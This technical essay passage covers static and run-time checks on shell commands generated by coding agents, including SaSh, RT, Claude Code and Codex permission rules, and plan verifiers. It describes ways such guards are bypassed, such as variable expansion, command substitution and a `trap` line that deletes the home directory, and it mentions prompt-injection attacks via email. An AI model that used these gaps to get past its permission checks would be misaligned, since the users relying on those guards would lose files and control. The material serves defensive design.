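| Replace tildes and variables | `~/todo.txt` → `/home/ana/todo.txt`<br>`$lists` → `work.txt home.txt`<br>`"$name"` → `"to read.txt"` | 6 |
| Split the unquoted results | `work.txt home.txt` → `work.txt` and `home.txt` | 7 |
| Replace file patterns | `*.md` → `a.md` and `b.md` | 8 |
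| Remove quotes | `"to read.txt"` → `to read.txt` | 8 |

The text has five words after `wc`, but `wc` receives seven arguments. The quotation marks kept `to read.txt` together as one file name.

The second step also handles arithmetic and *command substitution*, which runs a command and inserts its output. For example, the shell replaces `$(date)` with the current date. According to GNU's *Shell Expansions*, Bash, a widely used shell, adds a step before all of these called brace expansion, which turns `{a,b}.md` into `a.md` and `b.md`.

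The shell looks for operators such as semicolons before it replaces variables, which limits the damage a variable can do. If `lists` held `x; rm -rf src`, the shell wouldn't run `rm`. It would pass `x;`, `rm`, `-rf` and `src` to `wc` as four arguments.

### Permitted text with other arguments

Suppose a policy allows any file name without white space (`\s`) or the usual command separators:

```
git add src/[^\s;&|]+\.js
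```

All three commands below fit this grammar, and each appears to name one file in `src`:

| Text | Circumstances | What git receives after `add` |
|---|---|---|
| `git add src/*.js` | `src` contains `app.js` and `keys.js` | `src/app.js`, `src/keys.js` |
| `git add src/$X.js` | `X` holds `a.js keys.txt src/b` | `src/a.js`, `keys.txt`, `src/b.js` |
| `git add src/{a,../keys}.js` | the shell is Bash | `src/a.js`, `src/../keys.js` |

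The second command has the same effect as the earlier injection that inserted `keys.txt` between two paths. The extra spaces in that injection were already in the string the checker tested, but here they come from a variable that the shell reads after the check. CodeQL's *Indirect uncontrolled command line*, a help page for a security query, gives a harmless example in which the shell replaces two variables in the argument `dollar$separated$name` before it starts the program.

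The grammar also allows `git add src/$(reboot).js`. To work out the file name, the shell runs `reboot`.

An analyser could try to compute the result of expansion, but it would need the variable values and directory contents at the moment the command runs. Even a guard that parses each finished command needs this information. It is much easier to write the grammar so that permitted text can't trigger an expansion.

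### Why the git fragment is safe

The strict grammar for the git fragment does this. Its commands contain only lower-case letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots, slashes and spaces. POSIX lists the characters that are always special to the shell and those that are special in some contexts:

```
always:     |  &  ;  <  >  (  )  $  `  \  "  '  space  tab  newline
sometimes:  *  ?  [  ]  ^  -  !  #  ~  =  %  {  ,  }
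```

Of these, the commands contain only spaces and hyphens. The spaces separate words, as they do in the grammar. A hyphen can mark a range inside a file pattern such as `[a-c]*`, but the commands contain no square brackets. The shell therefore passes every word on unchanged.

The shell splits only text that came from an expansion, at the characters listed in the variable `IFS`. It would therefore leave the literal text `src/app.js` in one piece even if `IFS` contained a slash.

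Git might also read an argument as an option instead of a path. The prefix `src/` prevents this, because options start with a hyphen. Without the prefix, the restriction on file names wouldn't be enough, because the pattern `git add [a-z0-9_-]+` matches `git add --all`. A program that needs to accept names starting with a hyphen can write `git add --` before them. Bash Hackers' *End of Options* explains that many programs treat two hyphens as the end of the options and everything after them as ordinary arguments.

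The argument still depends on three assumptions about the machine:

- `run` uses a shell that follows POSIX. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, uses `/bin/sh` by default on Unix but Windows' own command interpreter on Windows, and the two have different special characters.
- The name `git` leads to the real git. Besides an altered search path, a function called `git` that Bash imports from its environment could take its place.
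- Git's configuration is harmless. It can make `git add` run another program on every file it adds.

The environment that runs the program has to ensure all three.

### Passing a list instead of a line

A program can skip the shell altogether. Node.js' *Child process*, the documentation for starting other programs, describes two functions for this. The function `exec` gives a string to a shell, while `execFile` starts a program directly with a list of arguments:

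```
const args = ["add", "--"];
for (const f of files) args.push("src/" + f + ".js");
execFile("git", args);
```

Without a shell, nothing replaces variables, runs command substitutions or splits arguments at spaces. If `f` is `x; rm -rf src`, git receives the whole string as one path and reports that it can't find the file. The string analysis also has less to prove. It only has to show that the program is always `git`, the first two arguments are always `add` and `--`, and each later argument fits a pattern for one path.

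The test on the file name is still useful. If `f` is `../keys`, the path leads out of `src`. Git also interprets patterns in paths itself, so `src/*.js` can match many files without a shell. An argument list offers no protection if the program being run is another interpreter, as in `execFile("sh", ["-c", text])`.

CodeQL's *Uncontrolled command line* recommends argument lists over single command strings where possible. But a call with an argument list can still use a shell. Node.js has a `shell` option that runs the command through one, and according to a warning quoted in graphql-js' *avoid spawn with shell*, Node.js then joins the arguments without escaping them. On Windows, programs need a shell to start `.bat` and `.cmd` files. A checker therefore has to determine the value of the `shell` option at each sink.

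### SaSh: modelling expansion in scripts

Agents also write shell scripts directly. Scripts routinely use variables and file patterns, so an analysis can't simply exclude expansion. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou et al., 2026) presents SaSh, which looks for dangerous mistakes in such scripts before they run.

SaSh uses *symbolic execution*. It steps through the script with symbols in place of unknown values and records what must be true of those values on each path. A solver then determines whether a path could lead to a harmful result, such as deleting the user's home directory.

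If SaSh knows a string exactly, it keeps the text. Otherwise it uses an abstract domain with three components: a known prefix, a known suffix, and a range for the number of words the string may become. This is essentially the earlier prefix-suffix domain with a word count added:

| Text in the script | Known part | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| `"$1"/usr` | ends with `/usr` | exactly one |
| `$1/usr` | ends with `/usr` | one or more |
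| `*` | none | one or more |
| `$((i+1))` | none | exactly one |

In `rm -rf $1/usr`, `$1` is the script's first argument. If that argument ends in a space, the shell splits `$1/usr` into two words, and `rm` deletes the system directory `/usr`. SaSh can detect the possible split from the word count, and the known suffix shows why it would be catastrophic. A file pattern always counts as at least one word, because the shell keeps the pattern itself if no file matches.

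SaSh can't look inside `rm` and other external programs, so Lazarek and colleagues wrote specifications for common commands by hand. Each has three parts. For `rm -r`, they are:

- Before the command, each path should be a directory or a file whose content the script has already read.
- If the command succeeds, each path is deleted.
- If it fails, nothing changes.

The condition about reading is a rough test for data loss. It also lets SaSh flag scripts like `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt`, where the second move overwrites the only copy of the first file.

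The specifications refer to a simple model of the file system, a map that marks each path as a file, a directory or deleted, and as read or unread. The map doesn't record which directory contains which file. This makes it fast to reason about, and according to Lazarek and colleagues it is still good enough to find real bugs.

### The Steam updater

In 2015, the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game platform, deleted users' files because of these two lines, which stand hundreds of lines apart in the script:

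```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the directory that contains the updater. `$0` is the path used to start the script, and `%/*` removes its last slash and everything after it. For `/opt/steam/update.sh`, this leaves `/opt/steam`. The script changes to that directory, prints its full path and stores it in `STEAMROOT`. The second line then deletes everything in that directory.

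If somebody starts the script as plain `update.sh`, there is no slash to remove, so the script tries to enter a directory called `update.sh` and fails. `echo` therefore never runs, and `STEAMROOT` is empty. The second line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file the user is allowed to delete.

A grammar over the script's text wouldn't catch this, because the text of the `rm` line is the same in both cases. SaSh finds the problem as follows:

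1. It treats the result of `${0%/*}` as an unknown string.
2. At `&&`, it follows two paths, one where `cd` succeeds and one where it fails.
3. On the first path, `STEAMROOT` is the current directory. On the second, it is empty.
4. At the `rm` line, it expands `"$STEAMROOT/"*` on each path and looks up the specification of `rm`, which deletes the resulting paths.
5. The solver finds that the path with the failed `cd` deletes everything under `/`, and SaSh reports the line.

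The full script has 450 lines, with 83 explicit branching points between the two lines that matter. To reach the dangerous line quickly, SaSh follows only one side of each branch on its first pass, preferring the side with more commands that can destroy data. It found the bug in 4.8 seconds.

ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, matches patterns in the source. Its developers added a pattern for this bug after the disaster. ShellCheck now warns about the faulty updater, but it gives the same warning if the script first tests that `STEAMROOT` isn't empty. Moving the slash from the `rm` line to the end of the assignment removes the warning but not the bug. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), an earlier position paper, compares two attempted repairs that differ by one character. One deletes files only if the directory isn't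 `/`, and the other only if it is. ShellCheck doesn't recognise that the first is safe or that the second is certainly wrong.

### How many bugs SaSh found

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 faulty shell programs with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 115 of them, 97 within one second, and produced no false positives on the corrected programs. ShellCheck gave a warning related to 42 of the bugs, but for seven of these it kept warning after the bug was fixed. When the researchers rewrote the programs with those 42 bugs to look different but behave the same, SaSh still found every bug and ShellCheck found none.

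Six of the programs came from incidents with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each is one to four lines long, and two of them wiped the user's home directory. SaSh found all eight bugs in the six programs. This is direct evidence on agent-written commands, but the sample is very small and includes only cases where something had gone wrong.

The only bug SaSh missed was in a Debian installation script that printed a list of packages and then deleted a directory the user named. Scripts are often meant to delete such a directory, so SaSh can't identify this as a mistake without information about what the script's author intended.

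The score of 115 out of 116 probably overstates how well SaSh would do on unfamiliar bugs, because Lazarek and colleagues derived its eight classes of error by reviewing the same programs. Their search of open-source projects is a better test, and it led to 70 new bug reports in 44 projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes. Maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. Many of the bugs were less serious than Steam's, such as error checks that could never run, but several could delete the wrong files.

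### Why SaSh can't serve as a gate

Almost any script is dangerous in some environment. Someone could start the Steam updater in a way that makes it delete `/home`, for example, and most commands can fail for reasons unrelated to the script. A tool that reported every such possibility would warn about nearly every use of `rm`. SaSh therefore assumes that things go well unless the script itself suggests otherwise:

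- A command succeeds, unless the script explicitly checks whether it failed.
- A command without a specification has no effect.
- Three passes through a loop are enough, unless SaSh can determine the exact list that the loop runs over.
- Commands that run in the background finish in order, as if they ran one after another.

SaSh also handles `eval` only when it knows the exact text, and it ignores `trap`, which schedules a command for later. As with the JavaScript analysers that ignore difficult features, each of these choices leaves a gap that an untrusted author could use:

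```
trap 'rm -rf "$HOME"' EXIT
```

This line deletes the user's home directory when the script ends, and SaSh doesn't interpret it.

An optimistic analysis can also miss accidents. The Steam script can still delete everything after a test is added that `STEAMROOT` isn't empty. If the updater is in the root directory and somebody starts it there as `./update.sh`, `STEAMROOT` is `/` and the test passes. Lazarek and colleagues nevertheless describe the script with this test as obviously safe, and SaSh no longer warns about it. The repair in the position paper avoids this problem by resolving the directory's path with `realpath` and comparing the result with `/`. But if `realpath` isn't installed, the result is empty, so the test passes and the empty `STEAMROOT` has the same effect as in the original bug.

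A gate would have to reverse these assumptions by rejecting unknown commands, considering every failure and covering any number of loop passes. Nobody has measured how many harmless scripts such a version of SaSh would reject. The gate would also have to finish its analysis, whereas SaSh can report a bug after exploring only part of a script. SaSh completed its analysis of 110 out of 119 correct scripts within one minute, but three were still unfinished after an hour.

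### RT: checking what passes through a pipe

Arguments can also come from another command's output. A *pipe*, written `|`, sends the output of one command to the next as a stream of text, and `xargs` turns that text into arguments:

```
find . | grep -E 'book[0-9]+\.txt' | xargs cat
```

This command is meant to find all files with names like `book12.txt` and print their contents. Its text never changes, but the arguments of `cat` depend on which files exist.

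Li, Lazarek and colleagues, in *RT* (2026), check such pipelines with *regular types*. A regular type is a regular language that describes every line in a stream. Each command has one type for the lines it can safely accept and another for the lines it can produce:

| Command | Lines it accepts | Lines it produces |
|---|---|---|
| `find .` | none | `.`, or `./` followed by any text |
| `grep -E 'book[0-9]+\.txt'` | any | the input lines that contain a match |
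| `xargs cat` | text without spaces or tabs, or text in quotes | any |

At each pipe, RT uses the inclusion test to check that the next command accepts every line that could arrive. The test fails between `grep` and `xargs`, and RT gives the witness `./ book0.txt`. A file name may contain a space, and `xargs` would split this one into `./` and `book0.txt`.

Li and colleagues repair the command with the stricter pattern `^\./book[0-9]+\.txt$`, which excludes spaces. The repaired command passes the check but also excludes books in subdirectories, which the original was supposed to find. RT can't detect this because all the remaining lines have an acceptable form.

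The output type of `grep` depends on its input, and so do the types of many other commands. `sort` changes only the order of the lines, so its output has whatever type its input had. RT writes this as a type with a variable:

∀α. α → α

For `sort -n`, which sorts by number, the type adds the condition that every line in α must start with a number.

RT uses transducers to model the text-editing commands `tr`, `cut` and many uses of `sed`. Without transducers, it would have to describe their output much more loosely. In the experiments, transducers reduced the share of correct programs that RT wrongly flagged from 20% to 4%. They can't model every command precisely. For example, `sed` can print each line twice in a row, and modeling this is subject to the same limit that made the automaton domain allow `cp a b.bak`.

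### How accurate RT is

Li and colleagues tested RT on 954 programs:

| Programs | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 730 | 703 (96%) |
| Faulty | 224 | 161 (72%) |
| All | 954 | 864 (91%) |

A tool that approved every program would score 77% overall, so RT's 72% on faulty programs is a better measure of its value than its overall 91%. That 72% is 52 percentage points higher than ShellCheck's result. RT also found 87 bugs that neither ShellCheck nor an earlier type checker for pipelines detected. More than half of the faulty programs came from a language model prompted to make common shell mistakes, so the rate could differ for mistakes that people or agents make by accident.

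RT took about 0.02 seconds per program on average, roughly the same as ShellCheck, and less than a second on the slowest. Its types are regular and mostly small. In the average program, the largest automaton had 11 states.

Of the 63 faulty programs that RT missed, 49 produced output in the wrong format, which RT couldn't detect because nobody had specified the correct format. Developers can specify it in annotations, which raised overall accuracy to 97%. The other 14 had errors that the types can't express. For example, `uniq` removes only neighbouring duplicates, so its input usually needs to be sorted, but a type that describes one line at a time can't specify the order of lines.

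For a gate, the annotations may be the most useful part. One kind states which lines a command may receive, so it works as an allowed grammar for the input of that command. A policy could require every line that reaches `xargs rm` to be a plain path inside a temporary directory:

```
\./tmp/[a-z0-9_-]+
```

RT would then reject the pipeline unless it could show that every incoming line fits. Li and colleagues didn't test annotations as a security policy, but using them this way needs no change to the inclusion test.

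The types of the commands would need more work. RT's database covers 71 of the 106 GNU core utilities, the basic commands of most Linux systems. RT treats any command missing from the database as accepting all lines and possibly producing any line. This is cautious about output but not about input, because the command may do something harmful with certain lines. A gate would have to reject unknown commands or require somebody to write a type for each. It would also need to check separately what each command does to files, since RT describes only the text that passes between commands.

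## Where the check would sit in a coding agent

Coding agents already check shell commands before running them. String analysis could extend these checks to programs that build their own commands, but there are simpler alternatives, such as testing each string just before the program sends it.

### Command rules in today's agents

In the coding agent Claude Code, users write rules that allow a command, block it or make the agent ask first. A rule is command text in which `*` stands for anything, so `git log *` covers every command that starts with `git log`. According to Anthropic's documentation, blocking rules override asking rules, which override allowing rules, however specific each rule is.

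Claude Code splits a compound command at operators such as `&&` and `;` and requires permission for each part. It also removes some wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` covers `timeout 30 npm test`. It leaves other wrappers in place, so a rule allowing `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`. Some rules account for word expansion. Claude Code normally runs harmless forms of `find` without asking, but it asks if the command contains an unquoted file pattern, because the pattern could expand to an option such as `-delete`. It also asks if it can't fully parse a command.

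Anthropic says that rules restricting a command's arguments are fragile. A rule for `curl http://github.com/ *` doesn't match the same request if the command uses `https`, puts an option before the address or keeps the address in a variable. The user then has to answer an extra question if the rule was meant to allow the request, or the request can get past the rule if it was meant to block it.

Codex, the coding agent from OpenAI, compares the start of a command's argument list with a pattern such as `["git", "add"]`. As OpenAI's *Rules* explains, the result determines whether the command may run outside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what programs can do. If a script consists only of plain words joined by operators such as `&&`, Codex splits it and applies the strictest result. If the script contains a variable, a file pattern or a loop, Codex treats the whole script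 as one unit. A rule that allows `git add` therefore approves `git add src/app.js`, but not this loop:

```
for f in app db-2; do git add "src/$f.js"; done
```

The loop issues only two `git add` commands, but Codex doesn't try to work that out.

Suppose the agent saves the git fragment as `tidy.js` and runs `node tidy.js`. That command contains only an interpreter name and a file name, so rules on command text can't restrict what the script sends to the shell. Similarly, Anthropic notes that a rule blocking access to a file doesn't apply to a Python or Node script that opens the file itself, and recommends the sandbox for that case.

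### Two studies of finished commands

The guard in *CARE* rewrites a command into a standard form, then scores the command's structure, its purpose, the paths it touches and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns. The guard allows the command if the total score is low and blocks it if the total is high. For totals in between, it blocks the command if any one signal is strong enough and otherwise leaves the decision to a language model.

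The evaluation used 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. The guard blocked 75.91% of the dangerous commands and 0.91% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, was 85.64%. The check took 2.32 milliseconds on average. Without the language model, it took 0.34 milliseconds and F1 fell only to 84.99%.

These results are good for a filter that can screen every command. On 300 harmless tasks, a model solved 57.00% with the guard and 57.33% without it, so the guard barely hindered normal work. But 53 of the 220 dangerous commands got through. A low risk score also doesn't guarantee that a command belongs to a permitted set, as passing an inclusion test does. *CARE* also cites a case in which a coding agent's validator and the shell interpreted the same command differently.

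Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tests the narrower question of whether a command can run as written. The verifier checks the syntax with the shell's own parser, looks for the named program on the machine, and compares the options with those in the program's help text. Althoubi ran it on 9,930 commands for 482 tools, divided equally among five categories: valid command, nonexistent program, broken syntax, invalid long option and invalid short option.

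| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program name and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, skipping one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The 50% in the first row reflects how Althoubi built the test set. The syntax and program checks catch every error of two kinds, which make up half of the invalid commands. In practice, the share would depend on which mistakes agents make. All the false positives in the second row are real options that the verifier failed to extract from the help text. Skipping the ambiguous options does not reduce detections in the third row because none of the artificial errors has that form.

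The verifier takes about 2.55 milliseconds per command once it has read a tool's help text. Althoubi explicitly assumes that the agent may be mistaken but isn't malicious. The command `rm -rf src` passes all three checks because it's valid.

### When the agent writes a program instead

Agents increasingly write a program that makes many tool calls, instead of requesting each call separately. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes one version, in which the model writes Python code that calls each tool as a function. The code runs in a sandboxed container and pauses at each tool call until the developer's system returns the result.

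This greatly reduces how much text the model has to read. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a script can go through more than 2,000 expense items and return the names of the two or three employees who exceeded their travel budget. On complex research tasks, the feature reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297.

The documentation also includes a loop that sends one database query for each sales region. With a query filled in, such a program might look like this:

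```
for region in ["West", "East", "Central"]:
    sql = "SELECT revenue FROM sales WHERE region = '" + region + "'"
    rows = await query_database({"sql": sql})
```

The source contains one call, in a loop that sends three queries. String analysis is easy here because a set of up to three strings describes the queries exactly. It is harder if another tool supplies the region names, because the analysis then has to allow any text between the quotation marks, including a name with a quotation mark that changes the query. A person who approves the program beforehand sees the loop but not the finished queries, and a guard that reads finished queries can check each one only when the program is ready to send it.

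### The proposed procedure

A gate based on string analysis would handle such a program in four steps:

1. Find the sinks. The tools are easy to list, because the developer defines them. The gate also has to include library functions that start programs or open network connections, unless the container blocks them.
2. Compute the possible-output language for each sink.
3. Test whether each language lies inside the allowed grammar for its sink.
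4. Run the program, refuse it or add a run-time test, depending on the result.

If every inclusion test succeeds, the program can run without further review. If one fails with a plausible witness, the gate can block the program and return the witness to the agent. For the git fragment, the witness is a bare `git add`, from which the agent can see that it forgot to handle an empty list.

A refusal is less useful if the analysis has lost track of the string, because the witness may then be arbitrary text. In that case the gate can test the string at the sink:

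```
if (!allowed(cmd)) throw Error("command not permitted");
run(cmd);
```

Here `allowed` checks the string against the grammar. The analysis can use this check like the one on the file name, so the inclusion test succeeds. The program may still stop at this line, but it can't send a forbidden command from this sink.

Christensen and colleagues built this fallback into their Java tool in 2003. Its library lets the programmer *cast* a string to a regular expression, much like a type cast. The analysis then assumes that the string matches the pattern, and the program throws an exception if it doesn't. They recommend casts for strings from outside the program and for places where the analysis is too imprecise.

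Their programmers were trusted, but an agent's program might redefine `allowed` or the functions it uses. The test therefore belongs outside the program, in the code that carries out the call. Programmatic tool calling already pauses the program at a suitable point, when the developer's system has the complete arguments but hasn't yet acted on them.

In Claude Code, the static part of the check could run in a *hook*, a command that the user registers to run before each tool call and that can allow the call, block it or make Claude Code ask the user. When the agent tries to run `node tidy.js`, the hook could analyse the file first. It would also have to make sure that the file doesn't change between the analysis and the run. Even if the hook approves the call, the user's rules for blocking calls or asking first still apply, so the analysis would add to the existing protection.

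Returning the witness helps an honest agent repair its program, but it also makes the analyser's gaps easier to find by trial and error. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent design that avoids this feedback. The planner writes one complete plan, and if the verifier rejects it, the request fails with no second attempt. This is safer, but it discards programs that a one-line correction would fix. One compromise would be to return witnesses but limit the number of attempts.

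The analysis would be slower than the guards that check finished commands. Christensen and colleagues reported a few seconds for small database programs, not counting loading and parsing, which typically took another five to ten seconds. A modern machine would be much faster, and the gate has to analyse each program only once, however many commands the program issues.

### Why not test every string as the program sends it?

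If a run-time test is good enough as a fallback, the gate could use it at every sink and skip the analysis. The test checks the exact string, so it never raises a false alarm over a string the program can't produce. It also works however the program built the string, including with `eval`, a computed property name or scrambled text, as long as the program can't reach the outside world by another route.

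Such a test also takes little compute, since for a regular grammar it reads the string once from left to right. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a run-time gate that applies more complicated rules to finished tool calls and still finishes within microseconds. The gate can use facts that don't exist before the program runs, such as whether a customer has confirmed a booking. In simulated airline customer service, it reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6%.

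Yu and colleagues also found that a gate can work reliably and still enforce faulty rules. A language model had translated the written policies into rules, and one of them blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules as defective. A grammar of allowed strings can contain similar mistakes, whether the gate applies it before or during the run.

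When every effect of a program passes through a guarded tool call, static analysis is hard to justify over a run-time test. Both keep forbidden strings from reaching the tool, and the run-time test is far simpler. The only advantage of the analysis is that it can show, before the program starts, that the test will never stop it, which can still be useful.

One reason is that a program may already have done something by the time the test stops it:

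```
run("git rm -r --cached src");
run(cmd);
```

The first command leaves the files in `src` on the disk but removes them from the next snapshot. The second puts selected files back in the snapshot. If a run-time test blocks the second command, the next snapshot will lack the whole directory, although both the test and the first command worked as intended. A static check would reject the program before it changed anything.

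Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents*, makes the same argument for agents in general. In his example, a malicious e-mail tells an agent to send a summary of the user's mailbox to an outsider. A monitor can stop the outgoing message, but by then the agent has already retrieved and processed the private mail. Meijer argues that checking the whole workflow before it runs prevents violations and avoids having to undo earlier steps.

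This advantage is limited because an approved program can still stop halfway if the network fails or the disk is full, so anyone who needs all-or-nothing behaviour needs a way to undo the steps anyway. If the program works on files, it can run on a copy that the gate discards after a failure. If the program doesn't need the results of its commands, the gate can hold them back until the program ends and issue them only after testing them all, which gives an exact check with no partial effects and requires no string analysis.

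Holding commands back doesn't work if the program needs one command's result to decide what to do next, as programs that call tools often do. Static analysis is therefore most useful when later strings depend on the results of earlier actions that are hard to reverse. Even then, the program has to test the returned text before using it in a command.

Static analysis is more useful for approving a script that will run many times. Suppose an agent writes a clean-up script that runs every night. A run-time test would block a forbidden command, but the job would then fail with nobody there to correct it. If the script passes the static check, no later list of file names can cause that failure.

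The approval must apply only to the exact code the gate analysed. A Claude Code rule that allows `node tidy.js` matches the command's text, so it still applies after someone rewrites the file. The gate could instead store a fingerprint of the script and every module it loads, and repeat the analysis if any of them changes. The assumptions about the shell, the search path and git's configuration also have to hold every night.

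Finally, the operator may be unable to add a test at the sink. For example, an agent may write a script for a customer's server or for a build service that the operator doesn't control. Static analysis can check the script before it is sent. This reason is much weaker on the operator's own machine, where the operator can usually replace the functions that start programs or send requests. Neither method checks sinks that nobody has identified, and only a sandbox limits what a program can do through them.

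### Restricting what the agent may write

A gate can also avoid difficult programs by accepting only a simpler kind. Meijer proposes that the model write its plan as structured data listing steps that call predefined tools. A verifier checks the plan against a policy before the first step runs. The policy might, for instance, forbid putting text from the user's mailbox in a message to an outside address. Checks that the verifier can't make in advance are left until run time.

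In another of his examples, a user asks the agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent writes one step that deletes `*.txt`. A specification that requires only that the two files be gone accepts this plan. Meijer therefore adds a *frame condition*, which requires all other files to stay unchanged, and the plan then fails verification. An allowed grammar could exclude the asterisk, but it couldn't identify which two files the user meant. The essay reports no measurements, and Meijer acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how planning in this format affects an agent's performance.

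*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent write ordinary Scala code. The surrounding program contains a placeholder with a declared type, and the model fills it with code when execution reaches it. The compiler checks the whole snippet before any of it runs. In one example, the snippet subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text instead of the required number. The compiler rejects it, so the balance stays at 100.

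On a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the snippets, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. In simulated customer service for shops, the compiler rejected 22.4% of snippets. Across 392 customer service tasks, the better of two models solved 76.0% with LACUNA, while an agent that uses ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%, though Zhao and colleagues call the two comparable.

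The types control which tools and data a snippet may use. They don't control the contents of a string, so a function that accepts any `String` also accepts `rm -rf src`. The developer can solve this by replacing the function:

```
run(command: String)              // accepts any command
gitAdd(files: List[SourceFile])   // accepts only source files
```

If only a trusted function can create a `SourceFile`, and that function checks the name at run time, as a cast does, the agent never assembles a git command. This works well when the agent needs a few known operations, but each operation requires a new function, while an allowed grammar can cover many uses of a command.

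In *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes Python, but the program must stay within a subset of the language that the user chooses. The subset might exclude `eval` or the import of outside packages. STELP then executes the program statement by statement and adds controls such as time limits on tool calls.

Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 safe samples and 470 unsafe ones, into which a language model had inserted known kinds of flaws, such as infinite loops and the execution of user input. It blocked all the unsafe samples and correctly ran 98.1% of the safe ones. None of the samples were written specifically to get around STELP. In a separate test, it added an average of 4.93 milliseconds to the running time, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

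STELP's grammar describes the program's source code. If the user permits `run` as a tool, a program that joins `"rm -rf "` to a directory name uses only permitted constructs. Restricting the language would still make string analysis easier, because it would remove many features that force the analysis to return "any string". Because STELP controls every statement, it could also test the finished string before a tool call.

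Other designs track where information comes from. Girrens and Wang's agent writes its plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a verifier checks the plan before any tool runs. Each value has labels that record how confidential and trustworthy it is. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the text tools return, these checks reduced the success rate of the tested attack to zero. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require acting on outside information.

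Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, track labels while the agent runs and prove the main security properties with a proof assistant. Their agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Labels and allowed grammars catch different problems. A label can block a harmless file name made only of permitted letters because the name came from an untrusted web page. It won't block `rm -rf src` if a trusted planner wrote that command as a constant. An allowed grammar rejects the command and accepts the file name, regardless of where they came from.

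*Grammar-constrained decoding* restricts the agent even earlier. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and the decoder rules out any piece that would violate a chosen grammar. If the model writes a shell command directly, the decoder can use the grammar of allowed commands, and the finished command is certain to conform to it.

If the model writes a program, the same technique controls the program's text but not the strings that the program later builds:

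```
run("rm" + " -rf " + dir);
```

This is valid JavaScript, so a grammar for JavaScript permits it. A stricter grammar could require every argument of `run` to be one complete, permitted command. No analysis would then be needed to guarantee that the program runs only permitted commands, provided it had no other way to reach the shell. But the stricter grammar would also exclude the git fragment, whose file names aren't known when the model writes the code. Similarly, Anthropic lets developers mark a tool as strict so that the model's arguments follow the declared format, but doesn't support strict tools in programmatic calling, where running code produces the arguments.

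None of the agent systems described here computes the set of strings that a generated program can send to a sink and checks it against an allowed grammar. SaSh and RT come closest. Both applied string domains to some shell code that agents or language models wrote, but to find mistakes rather than to enforce a security policy. The Java tool has most of the necessary parts, and Christensen and colleagues point out that only its front end depends on the programming language. A front end for agents' Python would face many of the same difficulties as one for JavaScript.
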